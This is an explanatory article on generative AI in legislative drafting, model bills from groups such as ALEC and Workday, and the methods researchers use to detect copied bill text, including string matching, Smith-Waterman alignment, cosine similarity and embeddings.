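# Machine-drafted legislation and the influence of organized interests

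## Who writes bills, and how AI came into the work

Machine-drafted legislation is bill text produced wholly or partly with a generative AI system such as ChatGPT. It adds another source of text to a process that already had many. Legislators often do not write the bills they sponsor. Staff draft much of the language, and interest groups and industry lobbyists frequently write bills that legislators adopt whole or with few changes, as legal experts explained in NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026).

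The old worry about who writes bills is that good legal drafting takes skilled people many hours, which a large company can pay for more easily than a tenants' group or a part-time legislator can. The company and the tenants' group are both organized interests, the usual term for companies, trade associations, unions, advocacy groups and think tanks that try to influence law. AI has now made a first draft nearly free for all of them, and for any citizen who wants one. How this changes the balance between them depends on who lacked drafts before, and on what else they lacked.

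### From idea to introduced text

The idea for a bill can come from nearly anyone. McQue traces the origin of a Vermont bill in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative, used a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to see how other states protect the data they hold. The search led her to ask the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, whether it had worked on such laws. She then introduced a bill based on California's.

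In Congress, the staff who turn an idea into a draft are usually a member's personal staff, who work for one legislator on every subject, or committee staff, who specialize in their committee's subject. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation, though experienced staff and finally the members vet it. Many state legislators have nobody to delegate to. Priestley and her colleagues in Vermont have no offices or paid staff.

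Executive agencies write bills too. A US department that wants new powers can send Congress a finished bill and look for a member to introduce it. In parliamentary systems such as Britain's, government lawyers draft most of the bills that pass. Lobbyists may also offer a complete bill or a paragraph for someone else's. Sanders and Schneier (2025) point out in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that lobbyists do this research and drafting at no charge to the legislator. Their clients often want a particular benefit or exception.

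The draft then normally goes to legislative counsel, the legislature's nonpartisan lawyers, who turn proposals into bill text and check it. They are not responsible for screening out language from outside the legislature, and some legislators ask them to include it. Michael Watson, a Mississippi state senator, described his method to reporters for a 2019 investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. He said he takes a list of issues to the legislature's attorneys, tells them other states must have boilerplate language, and has them put a bill together from the good pieces.

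Only a legislator can introduce a drafted bill. Committees and the full chamber can then amend it, and an amendment may be a single sentence. Policy staff have told Priestley they worry that a lobbyist could draft an amendment with AI, get it to a committee chair, and see it pass without any lawyer having read it. She knew of no case where that had happened.

### Model bills and ALEC

A model bill is text that an outside group, called the source group, writes for legislators in several places to introduce. This saves work on both sides, since the group drafts the text once and each legislator only has to adapt it. The practice is common, and the 2019 investigation found more than 10,000 copies over eight years.

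The best-known producer of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council, or ALEC. Conservative activists, including Heritage Foundation co-founder Paul Weyrich, set it up in 1973 to bring companies together with state legislators. According to Hertel-Fernandez's *Who Passes Business’s “Model Bills”?*, ALEC reported around 2014 that its members were several hundred companies and some 2,000 mostly Republican state legislators, about a third of all state legislators in office.

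A member legislator must sponsor any proposal for an ALEC model. The proposal goes to a task force, a standing group for one subject such as taxes or education, chaired jointly by a legislator and a private-sector member. The legislators and private-sector members meet together but vote separately, and according to InfluenceWatch a proposal has to win both votes. It then goes to ALEC's board, which consists only of legislators. If the board approves, ALEC circulates the text through its publications, events and website.

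Who controls the outcome is in dispute. ALEC's *Legislative Membership* page describes task forces as places where legislators develop policy and "welcome their private sector counterparts to the table." Bill Meierling, then ALEC's chief marketing officer, told the 2019 investigation that only legislators can introduce ideas and that the board rejects many of them. He may well be right, but companies still have a veto, because a proposal that the private members vote down never reaches the board. In a passage Hertel-Fernandez quotes, The New York Times found from meeting minutes that corporate members had sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators wanted. Those who sponsor a text also don't necessarily write it. ALEC's senior director of policy said that outside companies, attorneys and legislative counsels write most of the bills.

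Private members of an ALEC task force can have close business ties to its subject. Education Week (2012) reported that the education task force's private-sector chair that year was a co-founder of Connections Academy, a company that ran online classes in many states. According to Hertel-Fernandez, online-education companies have drafted ALEC bills that would require public school students to take online courses to graduate.

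Companies pay for nearly all of this. In Hertel-Fernandez's account, private members owed between $7,000 and $25,000 a year and legislators owed $50. By the 2019 investigation, the minimum for a company was $12,000, plus $5,000 for a seat on a task force, while legislators paid $100 for two years. ALEC's *Private Sector Membership* page lists the top tier at $25,000 and two task force meetings a year, in July and December. These sums are small for a corporate lobbying budget but not for a neighborhood association.

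Legislators get much more than bill text from ALEC for their $50 a year. In the early 1990s, ALEC answered 100 to 200 of their research requests every month, often within hours, and it also supplies expert witnesses for hearings. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled that he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

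The liberal counterpart is the State Innovation Exchange, formed in a 2014 merger that included ALICE, an earlier library of progressive model bills. Nonpartisan bodies also write model bills, and the largest of these bodies is the Council of State Governments. A copied bill therefore does not necessarily have a corporate author, or even a partisan one.

### Drafting, introducing and passing a bill

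Hertel-Fernandez argues that legislators rely on drafts from business when they lack the time and resources to develop their own policy, especially if they already sympathize with business. The staff, time, money and expertise a legislature has for developing its own policy are called legislative capacity. He attributes ALEC's success partly to its providing private resources to legislators who have little of this capacity.

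Critics of the practice often speak of capture, which is stronger than influence. It means that law regularly serves a narrow organized interest at the expense of the wider public. One copied bill is not enough to show this; it would take a pattern over many laws and a public that came out worse. Debbie Lesko, who introduced 31 bills copied from models while in the Arizona legislature, defends them as templates that let a legislator see what other states are doing and change what she dislikes, "instead of reinventing the wheel." If legislators use model bills only in this way, there is no capture.

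Inequality can arise when a bill is drafted, introduced or passed, and an advantage at one stage does not necessarily carry over to the next.

Drafting a bill takes legal skill and knowledge of existing statutes, or the money to hire people who have them. AI makes this part of the work cheap.

A draft needs a willing legislator to introduce it, and ALEC's strength here is its relationships with legislators. Hertel-Fernandez told the 2019 investigation that the group approaches legislators when they are first elected and builds lasting connections at annual events. A tenants' group with a decent chatbot draft still has to find a legislator to sponsor it.

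Passing a bill takes votes, committee time and people who will argue for it in public. ALEC claimed that states introduced 826 bills based on its proposals in 2009 and enacted 115. About six in seven failed, even with sponsors ready in every region. Continued advocacy after a bill is introduced matters a lot. Mark Behrens, the private-sector chair of ALEC's civil justice task force, belonged to a law firm that represents companies with millions of dollars at stake in asbestos litigation. Legislators who introduced the task force's asbestos models called him to testify as an expert at least 13 times.

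AI could therefore close much of the gap in drafting and leave the other two gaps unchanged. It could also widen those two if legislators receive so many drafts that they listen mainly to people they already know.

### AI drafting since 2023

The early uses were demonstrations that the politicians involved publicized. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had generated. It expressed support for Congress paying attention to AI and had no legal force. Lieu called it the first piece of federal legislation written by AI. Later that year Clyde Vanel, a New York assemblymember, said he had used an AI model to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements, and Ro Khanna, another California congressman, said ChatGPT had drafted portions of a federal bill for him.

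Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The council passed it in 2023, and he told his colleagues only afterward that ChatGPT had written it. Sanders and Schneier call it the first known AI-written law. They doubt that disclosure would have changed the vote, which seems right for a measure about water meters but is less obvious for one that benefits some people at the expense of others. In 2024 Alexander Kolodin, a Republican in the Arizona House, used ChatGPT for part of a bill regulating political deepfakes, which are fabricated audio or video of candidates.

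By 2026, using AI in legislative work was ordinary enough that few people announced it. South Dakota legislators have no full-time staff, and state senator Amber Hulse said in The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* that she uses AI for research, constituent email, speeches and writing legislation. Al Novstrup, a state representative who also helps run his amusement parks, compared the tools to internet searches and library books in an interview for Hult (2026), *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*.

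The Senate first let staff test chatbots and later moved to supply them. In 2023 it allowed staff to try ChatGPT and two rivals, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. An internal framework of October 2025 created a second tier of approval, for use with official Senate data. The first approvals under that tier, for Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT, came in March 2026, according to Firstpost's *US Senate approves use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot amid Anthropic row* (2026). Every Senate employee was to have Copilot plus a free license for one of the other two. The administrators' memo, published in full in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use in the*, lists "drafting and editing documents" among Copilot's uses. McDaniel (2026)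 reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most* that more advanced AI tools were still off limits to Senate offices that September.

The House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses in 2025 and made them available to offices in January 2026. About half were in use by that summer. House staff may also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, though House guidance forbids using AI to finalize legislation. Neither chamber publishes a list of approved AI tools.

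On June 24, 2026, John Hudson, a Washington Post reporter, posted a screenshot of an amendment to the annual defense bill from the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican. The summary her office had filed with it still contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:". According to The Advocate (2026), Luna answered that the chatbot had produced only the summary, that "NO Legislation is ever drafted with AI," and that all House bill text comes from the legislative counsel's office, which is not allowed to use AI. Gizmodo noted that she had seemed to confirm in an earlier post, since deleted, that AI had at least edited a bill. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641* (2026) follows her later version, and nothing public contradicts it. The episode is good evidence that staff paste chatbot output into official filings, but it does little to show that a chatbot wrote the amendment.

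Luna's general claim does not hold up, however. A Republican aide told The Washington Post that he writes appropriations amendments with Copilot. Two months after the incident, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) described staffers drafting legislation with Claude and ChatGPT, and TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) relayed a Politico report that such drafts were flooding House counsel. Counsel's lawyers are not allowed to use AI, but the drafts they receive may already have been written by a chatbot. Members were also uneasy about the use of AI for writing elsewhere in government. A few days before the screenshot appeared, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, had prepared *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would require the Pentagon to disclose any use of generative AI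 in its reports to Congress.

### The missing count

Nobody has published a count of AI-drafted bills for Congress or any state. The most informative documents, the drafting requests that members send to House counsel, are confidential. Researchers have measured related quantities instead.

In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check the full text of every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses (January 2023 onward) and the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings. He reports that AI has not changed the ideological content of substantive bills or the number that members produce. But he gives AI shares only for the Record, where they were about 3% for floor speeches and 26% for the written remarks that members insert. Gillham (2026), in *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, used the detector his own company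 sells and flagged 12.2% of floor speeches in 2026, up from 8.4% in 2025. The fourfold gap on speeches probably reflects different detectors, cut-offs and dates, but it is still a reason to treat any single figure with care.

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) examines texts closer to bills, the motions that individual members formally propose to the Swedish parliament. The team took 1,400 motions from before the chatbot era, had Google's Gemini write a counterpart to each from a summary, and trained a classifier on both sets. The classifier assigns a weight to each word and each pair of adjacent words, and labels a text as AI-written if the weights add up to zero or more. It flagged only one motion from the 2021–22 session (0.03%), which suggests that false alarms are rare. For 2025–26 it flagged 6.5% of motions,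 and 9.4% had at least one suspect paragraph. None of the texts disclosed any use of AI. The team's British figure, 2.1% in early 2026, is for written statements to Parliament and has little bearing on who drafts law.

The Swedish method would be hard to apply to American bills. Counsel rewrites much of what it receives, and a detector applied to the published bill would miss an AI draft that a lawyer had rewritten. Statutes are also formulaic whoever writes them, so a classifier has fewer differences to detect. Gillham cautions that the label on his speeches does not identify who drafted the words, and the same would be true of bills, since a staffer's chatbot draft and a lobbyist's could look exactly alike.

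## How copied bills are detected

To find out who supplied a draft, researchers compare the bill's wording with other documents. They look for text reuse, which is shared wording that suggests copying. The main methods all existed before chatbots, and they differ in how much a copied passage can be edited and still be detected.

Suppose a farm lobby writes the first of these three invented sentences, and the other two appear in state bills.

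- Model: A person may not fly a drone over a farm without the landowner's written consent.
- Near-copy: A person may not fly a drone over a working farm without the landowner's written consent.
- Rewording: Drone flights above any farm require prior permission in writing from whoever owns it.

The reworded sentence shares only the words "drone" and "farm" with the one in the model bill, but it would have the same legal effect if the definitions and penalties were the same.

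### Counting shared strings

For the 2019 investigation of copied bills, reporters chose a method they could explain to newspaper readers. According to the Center for Public Integrity, they collected more than 2,100 model bills by searching groups' websites, reading news coverage and interviewing lobbyists and lawmakers. They compared these with nearly a million pieces of legislation, most from 2010 to October 2018.

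Comparing every model with every bill in full was too slow, even with the equivalent of 150 computers running for months. The system therefore gave each document keywords, such as "guns" or "abortion", and compared a model with a bill only if they shared a keyword. It then reduced words to their roots, so that "walks" and "walked" both became "walk", and searched for strings of six or more words that appeared in both documents.

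A pair with at least one such string got a score on a 100-point scale. The score depended on the length of the longest shared string, the number of shared strings of five or more words, and the number of ten or more words. The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or higher.

The near-copy of the drone clause passes the six-word test. The inserted "working" splits it into shared strings of nine and six words, and a whole bill of such sentences would contain a great many such strings. The rewording shares no string longer than one word with the model, so the system would never score it, which has the same effect on the final count as a score of zero. Changing just one word in every six would also avoid scoring, because it leaves no six-word string intact.

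The high cut-off protected legislators from false accusations, but it also excluded about 10,000 bills scoring below 80 that the reporters thought were probably copies. The reporters also could not match a bill to a model they had never seen, and many groups do not publish their models. The published total is therefore best read as a minimum.

### Aligning two texts

A method from molecular biology handles small edits much better. Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published it in 1981 for matching genetic sequences, and it works equally well on sequences of words. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* describes the best-known tool that applies it to state bills. The tool searched more than 500,000 bills and 2,400 pieces of model legislation.

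*The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016) estimates that aligning the text of every pair of documents could have taken thousands of years. The system it describes therefore uses a search engine to pick the 100 documents whose vocabulary is most similar to a bill's, and runs the slow alignment algorithm only on those. This cuts the search for a bill's sources from days to seconds.

The algorithm fills in a grid. The words of one text label the rows, the words of the other label the columns, and each cell holds the best score of any alignment that ends with that pair of words. Let a(i) be the i-th word of one text and b(j) the j-th word of the other. Let s be the points for pairing two words and g the cost of skipping one. Then

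H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(a(i), b(j)), H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g }

with zeros along the top and left edges. The second option pairs the two words, and the last two each skip a word in one text. The zero allows an alignment to begin anywhere, so the algorithm can find one page by a lobbyist in a 900-page bill.

Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, ran the algorithm on the same collection of state bills. They gave 3 points for a match and took off 2 for a mismatch and 3 for a skipped word. LID's developers had found that these values worked best on 165 bills that experts had labeled by hand. With them, the grid for "over a farm without" and "over a working farm without" looks like this:

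| | over | a | working | farm | without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **over** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a** | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **farm** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| **without** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The first two words match, which brings the score to 3 and then 6. Skipping "working" costs 3 points. "Farm" then raises the score to 6 again and "without" raises it to 9, the highest number in the grid. Following the path back from 9 until it reaches zero recovers the alignment. The phrases "over a" and "farm without" would each score only 6 alone, so the algorithm treats the whole as one reused passage with an insertion. (Linder and colleagues also made the first skipped word in a row cost more than the next ones, because someone who edits a bill often inserts several words at once.)

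The near-copy scores 42 out of a possible 45 over the full sentence. If an editor replaced every sixth word, the alignment would still score 13 of every 18 possible points, but the string method would find no match. The rewording scores 3, for one matching word, which equals the lowest score among the 225 million alignments that Linder and colleagues computed. The median score of those alignments was 18.

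Bills can also match when no one has copied, because legislatures use stock phrases. New Jersey bills on every subject, for example, open with "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly". To discount such boilerplate, Linder and colleagues compare each aligned passage with 1,000 others drawn at random. They then multiply the passage's score by one minus its average similarity to those others, which lowers the scores of common legislative wording much more than those of unusual wording.

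The researchers tested the measure on 1,000 bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had listed in tables by subject. Pairs scoring above 100 were very likely to come from the same table, so precision, the share of flagged pairs that are correct, was high. Recall, the share of correct pairs that the method finds, was close to zero at that threshold, partly because two bills on the same subject need not share any text. Even so, the researchers describe the measure as high in precision and low in recall, and recommend it for finding near-certain matches.

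LID's developers found a decent set of matches only at scores above 100. Their public version gives 2 points per matching word, so a passage needs more than fifty matching words to pass that cut-off. A one-sentence amendment copied word for word would usually fall short.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity ignores word order altogether. It turns each text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, recording how often the word occurs. It then measures the angle between the two lists:

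cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

The result is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no word in common. The model clause contains "a" three times and twelve other words once each, so its squared counts add up to 21. The near-copy's squared counts add up to 22. Multiplying each word's count in the model clause by its count in the near-copy and adding the products gives 21, so the result is 21 / (√21 × √22), or 0.98. The result for the rewording is 2 / (√21 × √14), or 0.12.

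The measure is quick and suits bills that a researcher already knows concern the same policy. Jansa, Hansen and Gray used it this way in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* to see how much text states had copied in nearly 400 bills about 12 policies. It is poor at finding a short copied passage in a long bill, because the rest of the bill outweighs the passage.

The similarity score also misses some of the changes that matter most in law. Deleting "not" from the model clause turns a ban into a permission, but the two versions have a similarity of 0.98, the same as for the harmless change involving "working." Alignment hardly does better, with a score of 39 instead of 42. Furnas, in *Text reuse and Paraphrase Detection with Semantical Smith-Waterman Local Alignment*, gives the example of swapping "shall" and "may", which can significantly alter a provision. He proposes a version of the algorithm with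 smaller penalties for words of similar meaning, so that the penalty for "consent" against "permission" would be smaller than for "consent" against "tractor." But he tested it on politicians' tweets, and he thinks exact matches may be the right thing to look for in legislation.

### Trained classifiers and text embeddings

A classifier learns from examples that people have already labeled. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin built one for *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* that sorted state bills by whether they shared specific language with ALEC's proposals or only the underlying concepts. This at least addresses bills that express a copied idea in new words. They also had nearly 1,000 leaked proposals, which eased the problem of unpublished model bills for one organization, but researchers can't count on leaks.

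*Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (Kim, Griggs and colleagues, 2021) uses smaller pieces of text. Nine people labeled 4,721 pairs of subsections from bills in the Congress of 2009–10 as "identical", "almost identical", "related", "partially related" or "unrelated". The coding rules distinguished changes in wording from changes in policy, because replacing "tax credit" with "tax exemption" changes one word but produces a different law.

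The team then trained several language models on the labeled pairs. The best scored about 77 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while Smith-Waterman alignment scored 38. The comparison is a little unfair to alignment, which was designed to find matching sequences, not to sort pairs into five degrees of similarity. Adding artificial pairs, made by swapping words, inserting phrases and substituting synonyms, raised the best model's score to 80.

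It scored lowest, at 52, on the "partially related" category, where the human labelers also agreed least. On a separate set of longer sections that other researchers had labeled, accuracy was only 52%, against 43% for alignment. These models are small by 2026 standards, and a current one would very likely judge the pairs better.

Language models can also compare texts without such training, through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings are usually compared with cosine similarity too, this time by meaning instead of word counts. Long documents need to be split first. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which matched 91 model AI policies to a list of themes, cut them into overlapping chunks of 200 words because one embedding for a whole document would average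 a relevant passage with everything around it. The same precaution applies to a search for copied clauses.

Kim and colleagues selected only pairs of passages with an embedding similarity of at least 0.85 for labeling, yet the labelers judged 2,417 of the 4,721 pairs (51%) to share no policy idea. Newer embeddings are better, but a high similarity between two passages of legislative prose may still mean only that both are legislative prose about the same subject.

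A classifier can work without a model bill for comparison. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, trained one on about 103,000 congressional bills to predict from the text alone whether anyone had reported lobbying on them. It was right 78% of the time, and 88% when the lobbied bills were limited to those with at least 50 reported instances of lobbying. Rewording a bill might not defeat such a classifier, but its predictions are of limited use for detecting copying because groups also lobby on bills they did not write, including bills they want to block. Some of its accuracy probably comes from subject matter, since the sample contained 3,934 commemorative bills without reported lobbying and only 414 with it.

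### The Workday model bill

The most recent large application concerns bills about AI itself. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, searched 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 for text from three model bills. One came from ALEC and one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group. The third was reportedly written by Workday, a large human resources company, and became public only because the news outlet The Record obtained a copy.

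The team split the documents into sentences and dropped those under ten words. It then gave each pair of remaining sentences a percentage based on how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten of the model bill's sentences matched sentences in it at 80% or more. The near-copy of the drone clause would meet the 80% threshold, but the rewording would not.

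As a check, *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared the Lawyers' Committee model with the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a congressional bill that the Lawyers' Committee had openly endorsed. The two matched almost sentence for sentence, except that the bill lacked the model's title on data security. The paper counts 11 other bills that share substantial language with this model. Only four bills were highly similar to ALEC's model, which dates from August 2024. The totals are only roughly comparable, because ten sentences are a larger share of a short model than of a long one.

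The Workday model matched only state bills. The Record had already identified six, and the new analysis largely matched that list, but it added an Oklahoma bill and left out a Connecticut bill that fell below the threshold. The team had used only the latest version of each bill and had cut bills of over 5,000 words down to the passages around AI terms, keeping 23% of the text on average. Either step can remove copied sentences, which could be enough to put a bill near the threshold below it.

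Some of the matching bills date from 2023, before the template became public in March 2024. Workday may have shown the text to legislators privately, or whoever wrote the template may have borrowed from the bills. Pham and colleagues say they cannot tell which happened. With every method described here, shared wording is evidence of a connection but does not show who influenced whom. Establishing that takes other evidence, such as a dated draft, an email or an admission by the sponsor.

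The number of bills similar to the Workday model fell from five in 2024 to one in the first months of 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and organized opposition may have contributed. That seems plausible, but the number would also fall if sponsors kept the model's ideas and reworded its text.

### What AI rewording does to detection

LID's developers knew that a rewritten bill would escape their tool. They argued that the tool still made secrecy harder for lobbyists and legislators "by forcing them to rewrite every time". This was a reasonable argument when rewriting a long bill took a lawyer days. A chatbot can now do it in minutes and produce a different version for each of the fifty states.

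The Lawyers' Committee publishes its model bill and wants credit for it, so it has no reason to reword it, but a company that wants to stay out of the news does. Counts of copied text after 2023 may therefore increasingly capture the groups that never hid their role. A fall in the count for corporate model bills would be weak evidence that companies were writing fewer bills.

Embeddings should reveal some of the copying that rewording hides. *PADBen* (2025), a benchmark of general text, measured how far a passage moves when a language model paraphrases it. The paraphrases were 0.068 from their human originals, compared with 0.214 from text that a model had generated itself. Repeated paraphrasing increased the distance to the original from 0.085 to 0.134 but did not erase the resemblance. On this evidence, a search by meaning would probably place the drone rewording near the model clause.

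A method that can detect reworded copies of the farm lobby's drone clause would also find every other clause that requires a landowner's permission for drones, including those by people who had never heard of the lobby. I think this is the main obstacle to detecting reworded copies, and better models will not remove it. A long identical passage is good evidence of copying because two people are unlikely to write it independently. But two people can easily have the same idea, so the more rewording a method tolerates, the weaker a match is as evidence of where the text came from.

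A search by meaning is still a good way to decide which bills deserve a closer look. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) proposes having an AI agent find related bills by meaning and then run conventional measures of text similarity on them. Those measures would miss copying if the bill had been thoroughly reworded, and a person would have to look for other evidence.

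Detectors of AI authorship also lose accuracy on reworded text, and they could not identify the source group even if they worked. Wahle (2026), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, reports that people identified paraphrases by GPT-3, a model from 2020, with 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The best automatic detector reached an F1 score of 66. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which detectors that were nearly perfect on unaltered ChatGPT answers lost 12 to 13 points when the answers were translated, summarized or paraphrased.

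None of these tests used legal text. The closest work on legislatures, Suvanto and colleagues' study of Swedish motions and British statements, leaves rephrasing to future research. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers have a current chatbot reword a few hundred known model bills, hide the results among ordinary bills, and count how many each method finds. Until someone does, the loss of recall from AI rewording can only be inferred, though for the string method that inference is hardly in doubt.

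### Similar bills without a common author

AI may also cause the opposite error, making bills look copied when they were not. Suppose staffers in Ohio and Oregon each ask the same chatbot for a bill that requires a farmer's consent to drone flights. The two drafts could have similar definitions, exceptions and penalties even though no lobbyist was involved. This could happen often, since many offices rely on the same few AI models, but no one has published measurements of how closely AI drafts from different offices resemble one another.

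Bills have long matched for innocent reasons, such as two states copying a third or adapting the same federal statute. In those cases, an investigator can find the source document. A chatbot's answer usually leaves no public record, so a match between two AI drafts could look just like a match produced by an unpublished model bill.

Chatbots learn from public text, which includes published model bills and the laws based on them. A chatbot could therefore give a staffer wording from a group's model bill even if the staffer had never dealt with the group. A detector would correctly match the wording to the model bill, but a reporter would be wrong to infer from the match that a lobbyist had supplied the bill.

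Researchers could estimate the size of this problem fairly cheaply by giving the common chatbots the same drafting request many times, in different wordings, and measuring how closely the answers match. Only similarity well above that level would then count as a sign that bills came from the same group. Researchers would have to repeat the test as the models change. The boilerplate correction of Linder and colleagues would help a little, because it would gradually give less weight to phrases that chatbots use everywhere.

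Errors caused by chatbot drafting would be most serious for methods that infer a hidden source. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (2016) presents LobbyBack, a system that groups bills with shared text and reconstructs the model bill they probably came from. It is the most direct method so far for recovering unpublished model bills. If a lobbyist has a chatbot reword each copy separately, the bills may share too little text for LobbyBack to group them. If many offices ask one chatbot for the same kind of bill, LobbyBack could reconstruct a model bill that no group wrote.

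## How common model bills are, and which legislators use them

Roughly one American bill in a hundred is a recognizable copy of a model bill, according to the two largest published searches, both of which cover years before chatbots. Reporters in the 2019 investigation found at least 10,000 near-copies among almost a million bills, and legislators enacted more than 2,100 of the copies, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin looked only for state bills derived from ALEC's proposals, but over a longer period, 1995 to 2013. They estimated that legislators introduced 10,370 such bills (0.8% of all bills introduced) and enacted 1,573 (0.7% of all bills enacted).

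The two totals are close partly by coincidence, because the reporters counted only near-verbatim copies, while Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin also counted reworded ideas. Including reworded ideas from every group would give a figure above 1%, perhaps well above it.

*ALEC & State Legislation* (Jackman, 2013) describes a much smaller sample of bills that resembled ALEC models. Eleven of them, about a tenth, had Democratic sponsors, which implies a sample of roughly 110 bills.

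| Who counted | What they counted | Years | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Public Integrity and partners | Near-copies of any known model | 2010–2018 | 10,000+ | 2,100+ | about 21% |
| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin | Bills derived from ALEC proposals | 1995–2013 | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| Jackman | Bills resembling ALEC models | 2011–2012 | about 110 | about 10 | nearly 10% |
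| ALEC | Bills based on its models | 2009 | 826 | 115 | 14% |

Bills derived from ALEC's proposals do not seem to pass unusually often. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's percentages imply that states introduced about 1.3 million bills in those years and enacted about 225,000, or roughly 17%. The rate for ALEC-derived bills was 15%. The comparison is a bit unfair to ALEC because the other bills include many routine ones that nobody opposes.

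Copies' share of all bills is also a poor measure of their importance. The 2019 total averages about 25 copies per state per year, of which about five became law. Such a law might be trivial, or it might be one like Right to Try, which lets terminally ill patients seek drugs that regulators have not fully approved. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona, promoted that model, and 41 states and then Congress passed versions of it. More than 4,000 of the copies in the 2019 count benefited an industry.

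No comparable count seems to exist for the years since 2018, but the practice continues. ALEC reported that more than 400 state lawmakers attended its annual meeting in July 2026, and it published new model policies afterward.

### Legislators with little time and few staff

The most detailed evidence on who uses model bills is Hertel-Fernandez's study of ALEC, whose main data all come from 1995. He obtained an internal ALEC scorecard that listed 231 laws based on its models in 49 states. Kentucky's legislature did not meet that year. He combined the scorecard with a survey in which state legislators reported how they spent their time. He counted studying, developing and building coalitions for legislation as policy work, and campaigning, casework, communicating with constituents and district projects as non-policy work.

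His main model relates the number of ALEC laws in a state to four things:

expected ALEC laws = exp(a + 4.69T + 0.74B − 0.023L − 1.63P)

T is the ratio of legislators' non-policy time to policy time. B is the share of legislators who named business among their strongest supporters, minus the share who named labor unions. L is the liberalism of the state government. P is legislative professionalism, an index that combines legislators' pay, spending on the legislature and session length. A positive coefficient means more ALEC laws, so the model predicts the most such laws where legislators are busy with non-policy work, friendly to business, conservative and poorly resourced.

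The model predicts about 14 ALEC laws in the state whose legislators spent the least time on policy and about two in the state whose legislators spent the most. This comparison uses the two extremes, and the difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The median state enacted three ALEC laws, and only Virginia, with 21, enacted more than 14. The estimates for smaller changes are more reliable. If the time ratio rises by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much states differ, the model predicts nearly three more ALEC laws. The same rise in professionalism goes with nearly two fewer. Both differences are large given that states enacted an average of five.

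Illinois led in ALEC bills introduced, with 52, while California had 41 and New York 37. All three have relatively professional legislatures, so ample staff evidently did not stop legislators from introducing these bills. Big legislatures introduce a lot of bills of every kind, and it isn't surprising that some came from ALEC. But California and New York were among the states that enacted the fewest ALEC bills.

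State averages can be misleading about individual legislators, so Hertel-Fernandez also examined 1,236 legislators in ten states. Just over half had introduced or sponsored at least one ALEC bill. On average, ALEC bills made up 15% of the bills a legislator sponsored, but the median was 3%, so a minority relied on them heavily.

The 15% is an average over legislators, so it can be much higher than ALEC's share of all bills, which is under 1%. A bill with forty sponsors counts once in a tally of bills but forty times in legislators' records, and a legislator who sponsors five bills, one of them from ALEC, has a share of 20%. By its own count, ALEC was also responsible for twice as many laws in 1995 as in 2009.

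Hertel-Fernandez measured the help each legislator had by counting their positions as chair or vice-chair of a committee. Committees usually had staff even in states where individual members had none, and their leaders tend to know the subject. Legislators with no such position drew a predicted 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for those with three or more.

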